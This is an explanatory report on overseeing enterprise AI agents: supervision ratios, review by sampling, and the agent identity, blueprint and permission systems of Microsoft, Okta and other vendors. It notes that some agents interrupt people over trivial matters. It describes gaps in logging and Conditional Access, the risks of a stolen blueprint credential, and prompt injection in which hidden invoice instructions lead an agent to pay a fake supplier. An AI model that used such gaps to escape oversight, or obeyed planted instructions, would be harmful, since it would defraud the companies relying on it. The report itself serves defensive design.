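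Hochstein approaches the study from cognitive systems engineering, a field that began in the early 1980s with research on automation in safety-critical systems. One of its central ideas is that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it, and the growth of meta-work fits that idea well. Hochstein also cites a paper in which Gary Klein and colleagues argue that a machine needs a model of what its human partners believe and intend to work well with them. The agents that interrupt engineers over trivial matters lack such a model.

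He also notices that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, 80 percent waiting may be harmless. An agent that waits an hour for a careful answer could be more useful than one that gets a careless answer immediately.

Hochstein also worries about the decline in junior hiring, because senior engineers start out as junior ones. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy, which people usually develop through experience. If other companies do the same, they may eventually run short of people qualified to supervise agents.

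### How many agents one person can oversee

Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that human oversight works only for a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more than that, he thinks, even a team of people couldn't keep track of what the agents were doing. He supports the use of agents and co-authored a book about them, but he wants governments to outlaw large swarms. His example is the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a mathematical problem.

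Ten is close to the usual advice for managers of people, but Leth (2026) explains in *How many direct reports is too many?* that this advice has a weak basis. The popular figure of seven comes from a 1956 paper on how many digits or words people can hold in memory. The range of five to eight goes back to V. A. Graicunas, a consultant who in 1933 counted the possible relationships among a manager and the members of a team. He calculated that four people create 44 relationships and eight create more than a thousand. In practice, chief executives' teams grew from about five people to nearly ten over two decades, mainly because companies removed layers of management.

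Graicunas's reasoning offers some support for Davenport when agents work together, because each new agent can affect all the others. It applies less to the hypothetical company's 40 invoice agents, each of which handles its own invoices.

Practitioners report low numbers too. In *How many agents can you manage*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz writes that he can barely handle four, and that half the work is wasted because agents misunderstand him. He blames the available tools. *How Many Can You Manage*, a guide for software developers, estimates two or three agents if a person reviews every result, and ten or more if automated tests do most of the checking. These are personal estimates, but in both the limit depends on how much each agent needs from its supervisor.

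The number of agents one person can keep busy is the time each agent runs between stops plus the attention time per stop, divided by the attention time. The results below assume three minutes of attention per stop.

| Running time between stops | Agents one person can keep busy |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 1.25 |
| 9 minutes | 4 |
| 27 minutes | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 16 |

The shortest and longest times are realistic. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, and the longest 0.1 percent of runs exceeded 45 minutes in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An agent that runs for 45 seconds and then waits three minutes for a reply is idle 80 percent of the time, the same share as at Anthropic.

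Real limits are lower than those in the table because scheduling is imperfect and people lose time switching between tasks. Longer runs also produce more work to review. If each 45-minute run needed ten minutes of attention afterwards, one person could manage only five or six agents.

Anthropic's figures don't settle the argument. The 6:1 ratio is within Davenport's limit and the 19:1 ratio in research is about twice the limit, but both include subagents and probably waiting time. Engineers at Anthropic clearly can't follow everything their agents do, which supports him. Yet they reverted agents' code no more often than their own, so they may not need to follow everything to get acceptable results. The bank in McKinsey's example also exceeded his limit by assigning five people to supervise 100 agents, but the example doesn't show that the supervision worked.

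### Sampling, risk and review by other agents

Instead of watching every agent, a company can check a random sample of their work. Suppose the 40 invoice agents make 1,000 payments a day, ten of them wrong, and a clerk checks 50. She has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one error that day. After 20 working days she has probably found about ten, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but the other 190 wrong payments have gone through. She would also have a 95 percent chance of missing a single large fraudulent payment.

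Sampling therefore suits frequent mistakes that are easy to reverse. Software mistakes often are, because engineers can restore an earlier version of the code, but a company that pays the wrong supplier may never recover the money.

Reviewing by risk directs attention to the actions that could do the most harm. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* recommends that companies consider a manager's "span of complexity", which depends on the agents' autonomy as well as their number. The clerk might check every payment above $10,000 and ignore the rest. This would catch a large fraud that her random sample would probably miss, but not a thief who submits several invoices for $9,900.

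The company also has to set rules in advance for which actions are risky enough to need approval. It can't rely on agents to flag the important cases if they treat something as minor as a juice box as an emergency.

Agents can review more of other agents' work than any person could, and Anthropic's employees already use them this way. The evidence that this works is indirect, because the study compared agents' code with handwritten code rather than comparing reviewed code with unreviewed code. It therefore doesn't measure how many errors the reviewing agents caught.

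Automated review is easier to trust when there is an independent record to check it against. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a model labeled each session's purpose, and the researchers compared its labels with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions it labeled as creating or changing code. No such record exists when an agent judges whether a contract clause is wise. If the reviewing agent runs on the same model as the agent it reviews, it may also make the same mistake. A person still has to check the reviewer from time to time, which is also meta-work.

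None of these methods fully addresses Davenport's concern that large groups of interacting agents could cause harm through a combination of actions that each look acceptable. But a legal limit on the number of agents would be hard to apply. A company could merge ten agents into one that does the same work, as Sentry has done by choice, or replace permanent agents with short-lived ones so that fewer run at once. The limit would also count an agent that drafts meeting notes the same as one that makes payments.

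Any kind of review is much less useful when agents run on borrowed credentials, because a reviewer who finds a wrong payment can't tell which agent made it, and so doesn't know which other payments to check.

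## Giving each agent its own identity

Microsoft, Okta, Amazon and Google all offer ways to give each agent its own account instead of borrowed credentials. Their systems differ in whose credential reaches the business application, what the logs record and how well they cover agents built elsewhere.

### What borrowed credentials cost

Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to use Slack and GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The developer pastes a personal token for each service into the agent's unprotected configuration file. Both tokens give standing access, and nobody can later tell the developer's actions from the agent's. An attacker who manipulates the agent with hidden instructions (prompt injection) may also get the tokens.

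The agent also inherits all of the employee's permissions. Scalekit, which sells sign-in software, describes a senior developer who connects Claude Code to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The developer's account can push code, manage branches and reach stored secrets, so the agent can too, even if its task is only to list files. The employer's identity provider records that the developer may use GitHub, but it can't monitor or block the agent's individual actions there.

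If an invoice agent signs in as the finance clerk, disabling that login to stop the agent also locks out the clerk. JumpCloud, another identity vendor, gives this as a reason to give agents separate accounts, which an administrator can suspend without affecting anyone's login.

These companies all sell the alternative, but their argument follows from how passwords and tokens work, not from survey data or customer stories.

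### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft made Entra Agent ID generally available in April 2026, according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to the product's documentation, records that Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with its Copilot Studio tool to the new identities in September. Some related features, including policies for inactive agents, were still in preview in the fall.

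An agent identity in Microsoft Entra is a kind of service principal, the type of record Entra already used for programs. It has a permanent identifier, a changeable display name, a sponsor and a link to the blueprint that created it. The blueprint holds the identity's credential.

The 40 invoice agents could therefore share one blueprint and one credential, which is easier to protect than 40. But a thief who stole that credential could request tokens in the name of any of the 40, and the logs would record the thief's actions as that agent's. The thief might also create new agents. Semperis, a security company that tested the system during its preview, found that every blueprint had permission to create agent identities, and Semperis couldn't remove this permission. Microsoft advises against using a stored secret as the blueprint's credential in production and prefers a managed identity, which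 its cloud service stores and renews automatically.

Some systems, such as mailboxes and chat, accept only user accounts. For these, a company can give an agent a second account, which Microsoft calls the agent's user account. Each one belongs to a single agent identity and has its own identifier and permissions. Nobody can sign in to it with a password. Microsoft stated in its documentation that these accounts couldn't hold privileged administrator roles, but Semperis reported observations that didn't fully match this.

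When a company deletes an agent identity, Microsoft leaves the paired user account in the directory until someone deletes it by hand. The leftover account can't sign in.

### Owners and sponsors

Microsoft splits the owner's job between a technical owner, who manages settings and credentials, and a sponsor, who understands the agent's business purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Every new agent identity must have at least one sponsor, but the technical owner is optional. An agent's user account can also have a manager, who can request access for it but can't change or delete it.

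A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can turn it back on, according to a correction that Entra Diff recorded. The finance manager who sponsors agent 17 could stop it during a suspected fraud without waiting for IT, but would need IT's help to restart it.

The sponsor requirement ensures that an agent has a named sponsor, but not that the sponsor pays attention to it. An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor usually becomes the sponsor automatically. A group can also be the sponsor, and an agent can have up to 100 sponsors, which could leave nobody feeling responsible. To address the common problem of sponsors changing jobs or leaving, Microsoft offers automated workflows that notify managers and transfer the role.

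Okta doesn't require an agent to have an owner, but *Add AI agents manually* recommends assigning at least two so that the agent isn't left without one. An administrator can choose up to five people or a group with at least two members.

### How an Entra agent gets a token

When agent 17 works on its own, it exchanges the blueprint's intermediate token for an access token to the payment system. Entra first checks that the intermediate token came from agent 17's own blueprint. A thief who stole the credential for the sales agents' blueprint therefore couldn't use it to get tokens for the invoice agents.

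When agent 17 acts for the finance clerk, it also presents a token from her sign-in. Microsoft rejects the request if that token was meant for a different system, so the agent can't use just any of her tokens. The agent can also receive a refresh token, which lets it continue the clerk's work in the background.

The clerk may never see a consent screen, because agents in Entra can't display one. Instead, an administrator approves the blueprint's permissions in advance, and the agents inherit them. This saves the clerk from approving 40 agents separately, but it moves the decision from the person whose data the agents will read to the IT department.

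An agent needs one more step to use its paired user account. In Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol*, the agent uses its first intermediate token to get a second, then exchanges both for a token that lets it act as that account.

The subject of the token determines which security rules apply. Entra's Conditional Access rules can block a sign-in based on who is making it and how risky it appears. Entra Diff notes that a rule aimed at agent identities doesn't apply when an agent acts for an employee, because the employee is then the subject. If the company used such a rule to keep the invoice agents out of the payment system, the rule would stop the overnight run but not an agent working for the clerk. The company would need a second rule that covers the clerk.

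Agents also can't use Entra's sign-in pages, so they can't sign in to web applications through single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many applications. They have to use an application's programming interface instead. If an older application doesn't have one, an employee may be tempted to lend the agent a login again.

### What Microsoft's logs record

Administrators can filter Microsoft's sign-in log to show only agents. According to a Microsoft logging guide, the audit log, which records changes to accounts and permissions, has a field showing whether an agent was involved. A Microsoft FAQ from June 2026 said that audit logs didn't distinguish agents by default, but the guide presents the field as a change to the log's format, so the FAQ was probably out of date on this point.

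The gap is in the activity log for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface through which software reads email, files and directory data. According to the FAQ in June, this log didn't separate agents from other types of identity, and that seems to still be true. Microsoft's list of the log's columns, published for its cloud service in China and dated 25 November 2026, includes the application, the user and the service principal, but no column that marks an AI agent.

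Suppose agent 17 reads 500 emails overnight. The activity log records the requests under an application identifier, and an investigator has to match them with the sign-in log to learn that the application is an agent. If the agent used its paired user account, the requests would look like an employee's. An alert based only on the activity log therefore can't distinguish an agent from a person or an ordinary program.

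Companies also have to update their existing alerts. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that current monitoring rules don't recognize the new labels for agents, and rates the fix as low effort. Red Canary, a security firm that investigates suspicious activity by Entra agents, views the ability to tell agents apart from people and other software as the foundation for detecting attacks.

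### Okta for AI Agents

Okta released its product to all customers on 30 April 2026, according to SC Media. It first looks for agents the customer doesn't know about. Employees approve an OAuth permission request when they connect an outside AI tool to a company account, and Okta detects these approvals in Chrome browsers that the customer manages. Okta's *Give every AI agent an identity*, a product page from November, also lists cloud systems and employees' computers among the places the product searches.

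Administrators can also import agents from the platforms where developers built them. By the end of July, the supported platforms included Amazon Bedrock, Claude, Gemini, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to Okta's *New AI release highlights* (2026). Administrators register other agents by hand in the directory that lists employees, and specify which people, applications and other agents may use them.

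The administrator also chooses whether the agent proves its identity with a secret, a cryptographic key or only a client ID. Okta recommends a client ID alone for agents that can't store a secret, such as coding agents on an employee's computer. A client ID is public, so another program could copy it and pose as the agent, although that program would still need an employee to sign in. One agent in a directory can therefore be much easier to impersonate than another.

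#### Cross App Access

Cross App Access is a protocol that lets an agent connect to another company's application on an employee's behalf without a stored key (Okta, *What is Cross App Access?*). For example, an AI assistant could use it to get an employee's project milestones from a planning application.

1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider, which gives the assistant proof of the sign-in.
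2. The assistant returns the proof and asks to reach the planning application. If an administrator has allowed this connection, the identity provider issues a signed statement.
3. The planning application's own authorization server verifies the statement, matches the employee to one of its users and issues a short-lived access token.
4. The assistant uses the token to fetch the milestones.

The employee doesn't have to approve each connection, and an administrator can see and control all of them in one place. In August, Okta (2026) made the protocol part of its core sign-on product. クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026) reported that in November Okta extended its agent products to companies whose employees sign in through other providers, including Ping, Descope and Oracle. Those providers have to support the protocol too.

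Cross App Access works only when a person has signed in. Okta tells developers not to use it for autonomous agents or scheduled background jobs, so it can't handle the overnight invoice run.

#### The gateway

Okta designed its Agent Gateway for agents whose code a company can't easily change, such as those it buys from another vendor. The gateway sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks the agent and the employee it is acting for, applies the company's rules, obtains a short-lived credential and logs the result. The agent never holds the credential for the business system, so an attacker who manipulates the agent can't steal the credential from it.

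The protection covers only calls that go through the gateway. If the developer in Okta's example started using the gateway but left the old GitHub token in the configuration file, the agent could still bypass it. The product is also new. Okta (2026) offered it in July as a research release that customers had to request, so there is little experience of how it performs in ordinary use.

### Amazon, Google and the four designs compared

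Amazon Web Services gives each agent a "workload identity" through AgentCore Identity, part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A vault stores the tokens and keys the agent needs for outside services. When an employee first lets an agent use a GitHub account, the vault saves the resulting token, and the agent can retrieve it for later tasks for that employee.

Google introduced its agent identities in 2025 for agents hosted on its Agent Engine service. The identities follow SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, and each agent gets its own entry in Google Cloud's permission system. Google ties the agent's access tokens to a certificate, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

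| System | Credential used | What the logs record | Agents on other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A token for the agent, or for an employee with the agent as actor | Agents marked in sign-in and audit logs, but not in Graph activity logs | Yes, with guides for Amazon, Google Cloud and n8n |
| Okta for AI Agents | A short-lived token, which the gateway can hold for the agent | The agent, the employee and the outcome of calls through the gateway | Yes, by import or manual registration |
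| Amazon AgentCore Identity | The agent's workload identity, or an employee's token from the vault | Requests for credentials, in Amazon's own logs | Yes, if developers connect them |
| Google agent identity | A token tied to the agent's certificate, or an employee's token | The agent, and the employee when it acts for one | No, at its introduction |

"Yes" in the last column can mean different levels of control. A company that imports a Bedrock agent into Okta gets a record of the agent and can assign it an owner. But if the agent still signs in to the payment system with an old key, Okta can't limit or log those payments. Microsoft's guides for outside platforms likewise require developers to change how the agent gets its tokens.

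The four systems also overlap, and a company may need more than one. Okta (2026) sells its product as an added layer for Bedrock agents that already have Amazon identities. An agent with records in two systems could be disabled in one but still active in the other, so the company has to know which system issues the tokens its applications accept.

### Standards and chains of agents

NIST and the OpenID Foundation have so far published a concept paper and a white paper on agent identity, which describe problems and options but don't give vendors detailed rules to follow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is closer to a technical standard. Patel (2026), in *Okta Cross App Access (XAA / ID-JAG) in Nirmata AIControls*, explains that Cross App Access is Okta's version of an IETF proposal, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. In August the proposal was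 still a draft, in its fourth numbered revision, so its details could change.

The hardest unsolved problem is chains of delegation between agents. Suppose the finance clerk asks agent 17 to pay an invoice. Agent 17 asks a second agent to check the supplier, and that agent asks a third to look up the supplier's bank details. The bank system receives a request from the third agent, which has never dealt with the clerk.

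Token exchange, a 2020 IETF standard, can record this. A token can name the clerk as the subject, the third agent as the current actor, and the two earlier agents as previous actors nested inside. But under the standard, the receiving system bases its access decision only on the subject and the current actor, and the earlier agents are listed just for information. If an attacker had taken over the second agent, a bank system that followed the standard would have no reason to refuse the request.

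Identity providers don't always record the chain. TrueFoundry, which sells a platform for running agents, notes that Okta's ordinary token exchange passes on the employee's identity but lists no agents. Okta's separate product for connections between agents, generally available since July, puts the whole chain into the token and lets administrators decide which agents may call which others.

This could solve the problem inside one company that uses Okta throughout. If the second agent belonged to the supplier and signed in through another provider, both companies would have to trust each other's tokens and read the chain the same way. They would also need a way to limit the access each agent passed on to what its part of the task required, and to cancel the whole chain if the clerk changed her mind. No widely adopted standard covers all of this yet.

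Ely Kahn, Okta's chief product officer, told SC Media about a financial services customer with 2,500 agents in production, some of which were creating agents of their own. If each of the 2,500 managed ten others, the customer would have 27,500 agents to account for. Kahn didn't name the customer, and Okta sells a product for this problem.

### Agents that never register

An identity system can't govern agents that it has no record of. During the preview, Microsoft's overview page had separate categories for agents with no identity and agents still using the older service principals, according to Semperis. Security specialists call unapproved agents "shadow" agents.

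The methods for finding agents miss different ones. Okta's browser check can detect an employee approving an OAuth connection, but pasting a key into a configuration file involves no approval. In June, Microsoft was previewing a method that looks for agents in a company's network traffic to the internet (Entra Diff, 2026). It might catch an agent that uses a pasted key, but would probably miss one that runs entirely on an outside vendor's servers, because that traffic never crosses the company's network.

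After finding an agent, someone still has to learn what it does, assign it an owner, register it and replace its borrowed credentials. Until someone cancels the old key, the agent can keep working as before, even if it has an entry in the directory.

### Agents that end within minutes

Short-lived agents can create the opposite problem of too many identities to manage. The hypothetical company that creates 30,000 two-minute agents a day starts about 21 every minute. When another vendor's platform creates agent identities without a signed-in user, Microsoft limits it to 250 per blueprint. If the company gave each agent a new identity under one blueprint and didn't delete the old ones, it would reach that limit in about 12 minutes.

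Deleting each identity when its agent finished would keep the number in use at about 42, but the company would have to create and delete 30,000 a day. Microsoft warns that creating identities in quick succession sometimes fails and advises developers to build in retries. It exempts its own platforms from the 250 limit, which gives companies that create many agents a reason to build them on those platforms.

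A simpler approach is to give each type of agent one identity that thousands of runs share. The log would then show that an invoice agent made a payment but not which run made it, so the company would have to add a run number to its own records. Without that number, it would have a milder form of the problem that borrowed credentials cause.

Periodic reviews are too slow for short-lived agents. Microsoft's preview policy for inactive agents notifies the owner after 60 days, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. An agent that worked for two minutes could therefore leave behind a usable identity for three months. If the company instead deletes each identity promptly, reviewers will have no identities to examine at the end of the quarter and will have to rely on logs.

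### What an identity can't show

A correctly identified agent can still make bad decisions or be manipulated. If a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions for agent 17 to use a new bank account, the agent may send the payment there with a valid token, and every log entry will be accurate.

Patel, whose company sells monitoring software, says that Cross App Access determines whether an agent may act for a particular employee, but that recording what the agent then does requires another tool. Even a complete record of the agent's actions might not reveal the hidden text that caused them. To find that text, an investigator would need the invoice and the instructions the model received.

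Okta's gateway has a similar limit. It can stop a manipulated agent from leaking a credential, but the agent can still misuse the credential without seeing it, for example by making any payment the company's rules allow.

Separate identities are most useful after someone notices the fraud. An investigator could list every payment that agent 17 made that night, check whether the other 39 agents had processed invoices from the same supplier, and ask the sponsor what the agent was supposed to do. Until someone notices, the amount a thief can take depends on which suppliers agent 17 is allowed to pay and how much it is allowed to send them.

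## Role blueprints and the limits they set

A role blueprint can keep agent 17 from adding suppliers, but capping the size of its payments requires a different kind of control that checks each action as the agent attempts it.

### Three meanings of "blueprint"

In Microsoft Entra, a blueprint is a directory object through which agents get permissions. Entra enforces those permissions regardless of the model's output.

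A blueprint can also be a written job description for an agent. Salesforce's *Build Secure and Compliant AI Agents* includes one for an agent that helps business partners through a web portal. It lists the agent's data, actions and guardrails (rules about what it must or must not do). The agent can read a contact's name, email address and account and can create support cases, but it must not estimate a partner's commission. Such a description has no effect until someone turns it into permissions, code or instructions to the model.

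On 16 March, Okta (2026) announced a "blueprint for the secure agentic enterprise", a framework that companies can follow to establish where their agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. This blueprint is closer to a checklist for a security department, and it does not give any agent permissions. Okta called its own product the "first and best implementation" of the framework.

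### What a Microsoft blueprint contains

Microsoft says all agents made from one blueprint share a description, a verified publisher, a set of roles for the people who use them, and settings for what their access tokens contain. They also share the blueprint's credential. In tests for Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a researcher couldn't add separate credentials to the agent identities.

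The blueprint itself can only create or remove agent identities, so it can't, for example, read an invoice or make a payment. Compass Security largely confirmed this in tests. Even after an administrator approved other permissions, the blueprint's own tokens carried only the rights to create agent identities and manage their paired user accounts. This limit offers little protection if someone steals the blueprint's credential, because the thief can use it to sign in as one of the agents.

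Permissions reach the agents in four steps, which Microsoft divides between the developer, an administrator and Entra.

1. The developer lists the permissions that the agents need from the start. Microsoft calls this list "required resource access". Administrators see it when they review the agent, but it grants nothing.
2. The developer separately lists the applications whose permissions the agents may inherit. These "inheritable permissions" also grant nothing by themselves.
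3. An administrator consents to the permissions on the blueprint principal, an object that represents the blueprint in one customer's directory, or tenant.
4. When an agent requests a token, Entra adds the inherited permissions to any that an administrator has granted to that agent alone.

The developer's lists of required and inheritable permissions can differ. Microsoft gives the example of an agent for sensitive administrative tasks, whose developer requires powerful permissions but deliberately doesn't make them inheritable. An administrator must then decide separately for each installation whether to grant them. The developer of a help desk agent might instead require almost no permissions at first, but let agents inherit those that a customer later approves for optional features. Administrators who read only the required list could therefore underestimate what the agents may eventually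 do.

A software company can publish one blueprint to many customers. Each customer that adds the blueprint gets a separate principal, so consent at one company gives the agents no access at another. The audit log records the principal as the creator of new agents. A customer can remove the blueprint from its tenant by deleting the principal.

Developers now have less precise control over which permissions agents inherit from a blueprint. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* lists only two settings for each application, all permissions or none, for up to 50 applications. A Microsoft guide for administrators advises starting with a short list of named permissions, an option Compass Security described in June, but the newer configuration instructions no longer list it. Developers can still set delegated and autonomous access separately, so agents could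 inherit permissions for helping a signed-in clerk but not for working alone at night.

An agent's page in the Entra admin center lists only the permissions granted to that agent individually. To find the permissions it inherits, an auditor has to check its blueprint and the blueprint's principal.

Administrators can also attach Conditional Access policies to a blueprint. A single policy could keep all 40 invoice agents, and any the company creates later, out of the HR system.

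### One change to 40 invoice agents

Suppose the company makes its 40 invoice agents from one blueprint. Its payment system has separate permissions for reading orders, creating payments and adding suppliers. The developer has made that system's permissions inheritable, and an administrator has approved the ones for reading orders and creating payments. If the company creates a forty-first agent from the blueprint next month, that agent automatically gets the same access.

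Later, one agent needs to register new suppliers, so an administrator approves that permission on the blueprint principal. All 40 agents receive it with their next tokens, though the other 39 don't need it. Hidden instructions in an invoice could now lead any of them to add a fake supplier and pay it. The administrator should have granted the permission directly to only that agent.

Giving one agent less access is harder. Entra adds an agent's individual permissions to those it inherits from its blueprint, so the agent can't have less access than the blueprint provides. If the company wanted agent 17 to read orders without making payments, it would have to remove the payment permission from the blueprint and grant it to the other 39 agents individually, or create a second blueprint.

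If an administrator makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, configuring 40 agents separately by hand gives a 33 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Using a blueprint lowers the chance of a mistake to 1 percent, but a mistake affects all 40 agents. The expected number of misconfigured agents is 0.4 either way. The blueprint is still better if the company uses some of the time it saves to review that one configuration, and it makes a mistake quicker to correct. It is worse if 40 faulty agents could do damage the company couldn't survive.

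A stolen credential is a more serious shared failure. It gives the thief the combined permissions of all 40 agents, as Datadog Security Labs explained in *Entra Agent ID* (2026). If 39 agents can only pay invoices and one can also add suppliers, the thief can do both. The potential damage grows each time the company uses the blueprint for an agent with a new task.

When a vendor publishes the blueprint, one stolen credential can affect many companies. The vendor keeps the credential in its own tenant, where customers can't see or replace it. If a vendor had 300 customers with 40 agents each, a thief with that credential could control 12,000 agents. In a July follow-up, Datadog Security Labs advised customers to recreate such a blueprint in their own tenant if they can, and otherwise to treat every permission they give its agents as access granted to the vendor.

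Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint has the same power as someone who steals an existing one. Compass Security ran about 460 tests to find out who could change blueprints and agents. Blueprint owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could make every change it tried on a blueprint. Sponsors could only add more sponsors, although the tests didn't include disabling an agent. Datadog recommends giving these powers to few people and setting an alert for new blueprint credentials.

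### What Microsoft blocks for every agent

Microsoft sets some limits on all agents, whatever their blueprint. It says that agents can't hold powerful directory roles such as Global Administrator or User Administrator, and that even an administrator can't give them certain high-risk permissions, such as full control of all user accounts.

Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 systems to an agent. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944, or 91 percent. Many permissions do little harm, but Compass classified six of the allowed ones as dangerous. One of the six lets an agent modify applications and add credentials to them, much like a permission that Microsoft blocks. Datadog found in July that agents could also receive permissions to change any user's sign-in credentials. Microsoft expects its lists to change, so it may have since closed some of these gaps.

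Microsoft lists AI Administrator among the roles that agents may hold. In Compass's tests, it was one of the roles that could add credentials to blueprints. If the role works the same way when an agent holds it, that agent could take over agents made from other blueprints.

These tests measured which permissions Microsoft blocks, not how many incidents narrower permissions prevent or how much they reduce losses. A company can at least measure how much unnecessary access its own agents have. Microsoft recommends checking which inherited permissions agents use and removing the others. In July, Okta announced a feature that automatically revokes an agent's stale connections.

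If the invoice agents used only two of their 12 approved permissions in three months, removing the other ten would limit what a thief could do without affecting the agents' normal work. The company would first have to check that none of the ten was needed for a rare task, such as closing the accounts at the end of the year.

### When to use more than one blueprint

Microsoft recommends one blueprint per "trust boundary", meaning a group of agents that a single break-in would probably compromise together. Agents that share servers, files, secrets and a network belong to the same group. Giving them separate credentials would add little protection, because an attacker who got into the server could take them all. Microsoft doesn't recommend adding a blueprint just to run more copies of an agent.

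This rule is about credentials, and it can conflict with having one template per role. A company that runs its invoice and recruitment agents on the same server could put both under one blueprint and still follow Microsoft's advice, but the recruitment agents would then inherit the permission to make payments. The company could avoid this by granting payment access to each invoice agent individually, but it would lose much of the convenience of a blueprint. A separate blueprint for agents that handle money is probably worth the small extra effort.

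### How other vendors define an agent's role

Software outside the model enforces some limits on an agent's role, while other limits are only instructions that the model reads. A model usually follows its instructions, but it can misunderstand them, and an attacker may be able to override them through prompt injection. In either case, the software still blocks any action the agent lacks permission to take.

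#### Salesforce

Salesforce uses both kinds of limit. Olfa Kharrat, a director of product management at the company, explains that its Agentforce product divides an agent's work into "jobs-to-be-done", each with a scope, instructions and a set of permitted actions. Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* describes guardrails as instructions that typically begin with words such as "Always" or "Never". The rule against estimating commissions would be one of these, so it works only if the model follows it.

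An agent can reach only the records that its user account can, according to an answer in Salesforce's online community. The advice there for developers is to run actions with that account's rights and to use the system's broader rights only in narrow cases that someone has reviewed.

Salesforce also sells a middle option, in which developers store values in variables and use filters to control which actions are available. Salesforce's *Control Agent Access and Decision Making with Variables and Filters* (2025) gives the example of an action that checks whether a user is verified and returns true or false. Other actions depend on the result, so the model must not be able to change it. Salesforce calls this logic deterministic, meaning the same values always give the same outcome.

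Salesforce Ben, a website for people who work with Salesforce products, disagrees, warning that variables and filters rely on non-deterministic reasoning. It recommends using Flow or Apex, Salesforce's tools for automation and code, to add failsafes to critical processes. A company can follow the stricter advice for payments without settling the dispute, since an extra check in code is a small burden compared with a fraudulent payment.

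#### ServiceNow and Workday

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that access control lists (ACLs) control who can invoke an agent, while user identities and "role masking" limit what the agent can do. With masking, an agent that runs as the person who invoked it gets only the roles that the person has and an administrator has approved for the agent. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* notes that without masking, the agent inherits all of that person's roles.

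ServiceNow can apply masks to a workflow, then to an agent within it, then to each of the agent's tools. Each mask can remove roles but can't add any. Suppose a finance clerk can read orders, create payments, add suppliers and edit staff records. The workflow's mask could remove access to staff records, the agent's mask could remove the right to add suppliers, and an order-search tool's mask could leave only the right to read orders. Masking doesn't apply to agents that run under their own accounts, so administrators have to keep those accounts' roles narrow.

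Workday, which sells HR and finance software, gives each agent its own identity and activity log. Customers can set different restrictions depending on whether an agent works alone or for an employee. For example, an agent helping one employee look up pay doesn't need to see everyone's salary.

#### OpenAI

In February, OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, a platform for running agents in large companies, and promised each agent its own identity with "explicit permissions and guardrails". OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how Frontier enforces these limits. It has published more detail about its workspace agents, which employees build in ChatGPT.

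OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes limits on the values that an agent may send to an application. Administrators can set these limits for the whole workspace, and an agent's builder can set them for that agent. A limit could, for example, allow an agent to send email only to addresses at the company's own domain. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder describes the restriction in ordinary language and reviews the rule that the software generates. The builder should also test the rule, because it may not match the description.

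The limits apply to an agent's requests and not to the data it gets back. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A search for something else could still return a message containing that word.

| Product | Limits that software enforces | Limits that depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | Account permissions and checks in code, with filters in dispute | Scope and "Always" or "Never" rules |
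| ServiceNow AI agents | Access lists, role masks and approval steps | None of the controls described here |
| Workday agents | Permissions for each way of working | None of the controls described here |
| OpenAI workspace agents | Limits on requests, and approval steps | The agent's written instructions |

### Checks at the moment of action

An access token reflects what an agent was allowed to do when the identity provider issued it. Circumstances can change before the token expires. Okta gives the examples of a contractor who leaves a project and a manager who goes on vacation. Its Fine-Grained Authorization product instead checks each action when the agent attempts it, based on the agent, the employee it is acting for and the record it is trying to use.

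In Okta's example, a procurement agent may approve invoices up to $10,000. The limit belongs to the employee the agent is acting for, so the same agent could approve invoices up to $10,000 for one manager and up to $2,000 for another. This helps with an agent that serves a whole accounts team, as long as each request comes from one identifiable member.

Suppose agent 17 gets a one-hour token at 9:00 to approve invoices on behalf of a manager whose limit is $10,000. At 9:20, the company lowers her limit to $5,000. When the agent tries to approve an $8,000 invoice at 9:25, a check against her current limit blocks it. A payment system that relied only on the token would have accepted the request.

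The check works only if the payment system, or a gateway in front of it, requests a decision before every payment and enforces it. The company also has to keep its approval limits up to date. No employee is signed in during the overnight invoice run, so the company has to set a limit for the agent itself. Okta describes the example as using two of its products together, which suggests that customers have to set it up themselves.

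### Human approval

Some actions need a person's judgment because no fixed rule can determine whether they are right. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a supervised mode in which a person must approve a tool's sensitive actions. Developers can choose this mode for each tool, so an invoice agent could search orders without approval but need it before paying.

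OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval by default before they change anything in a connected application. But an agent's builder can change this setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask" for some applications. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that the workspace's approval settings cover only ChatGPT conversations, while workspace agents follow their builder's settings. An administrator who requires approval across the workspace might wrongly assume that agents have to ask too. Administrators have stronger options, such as turning off an application's write actions.

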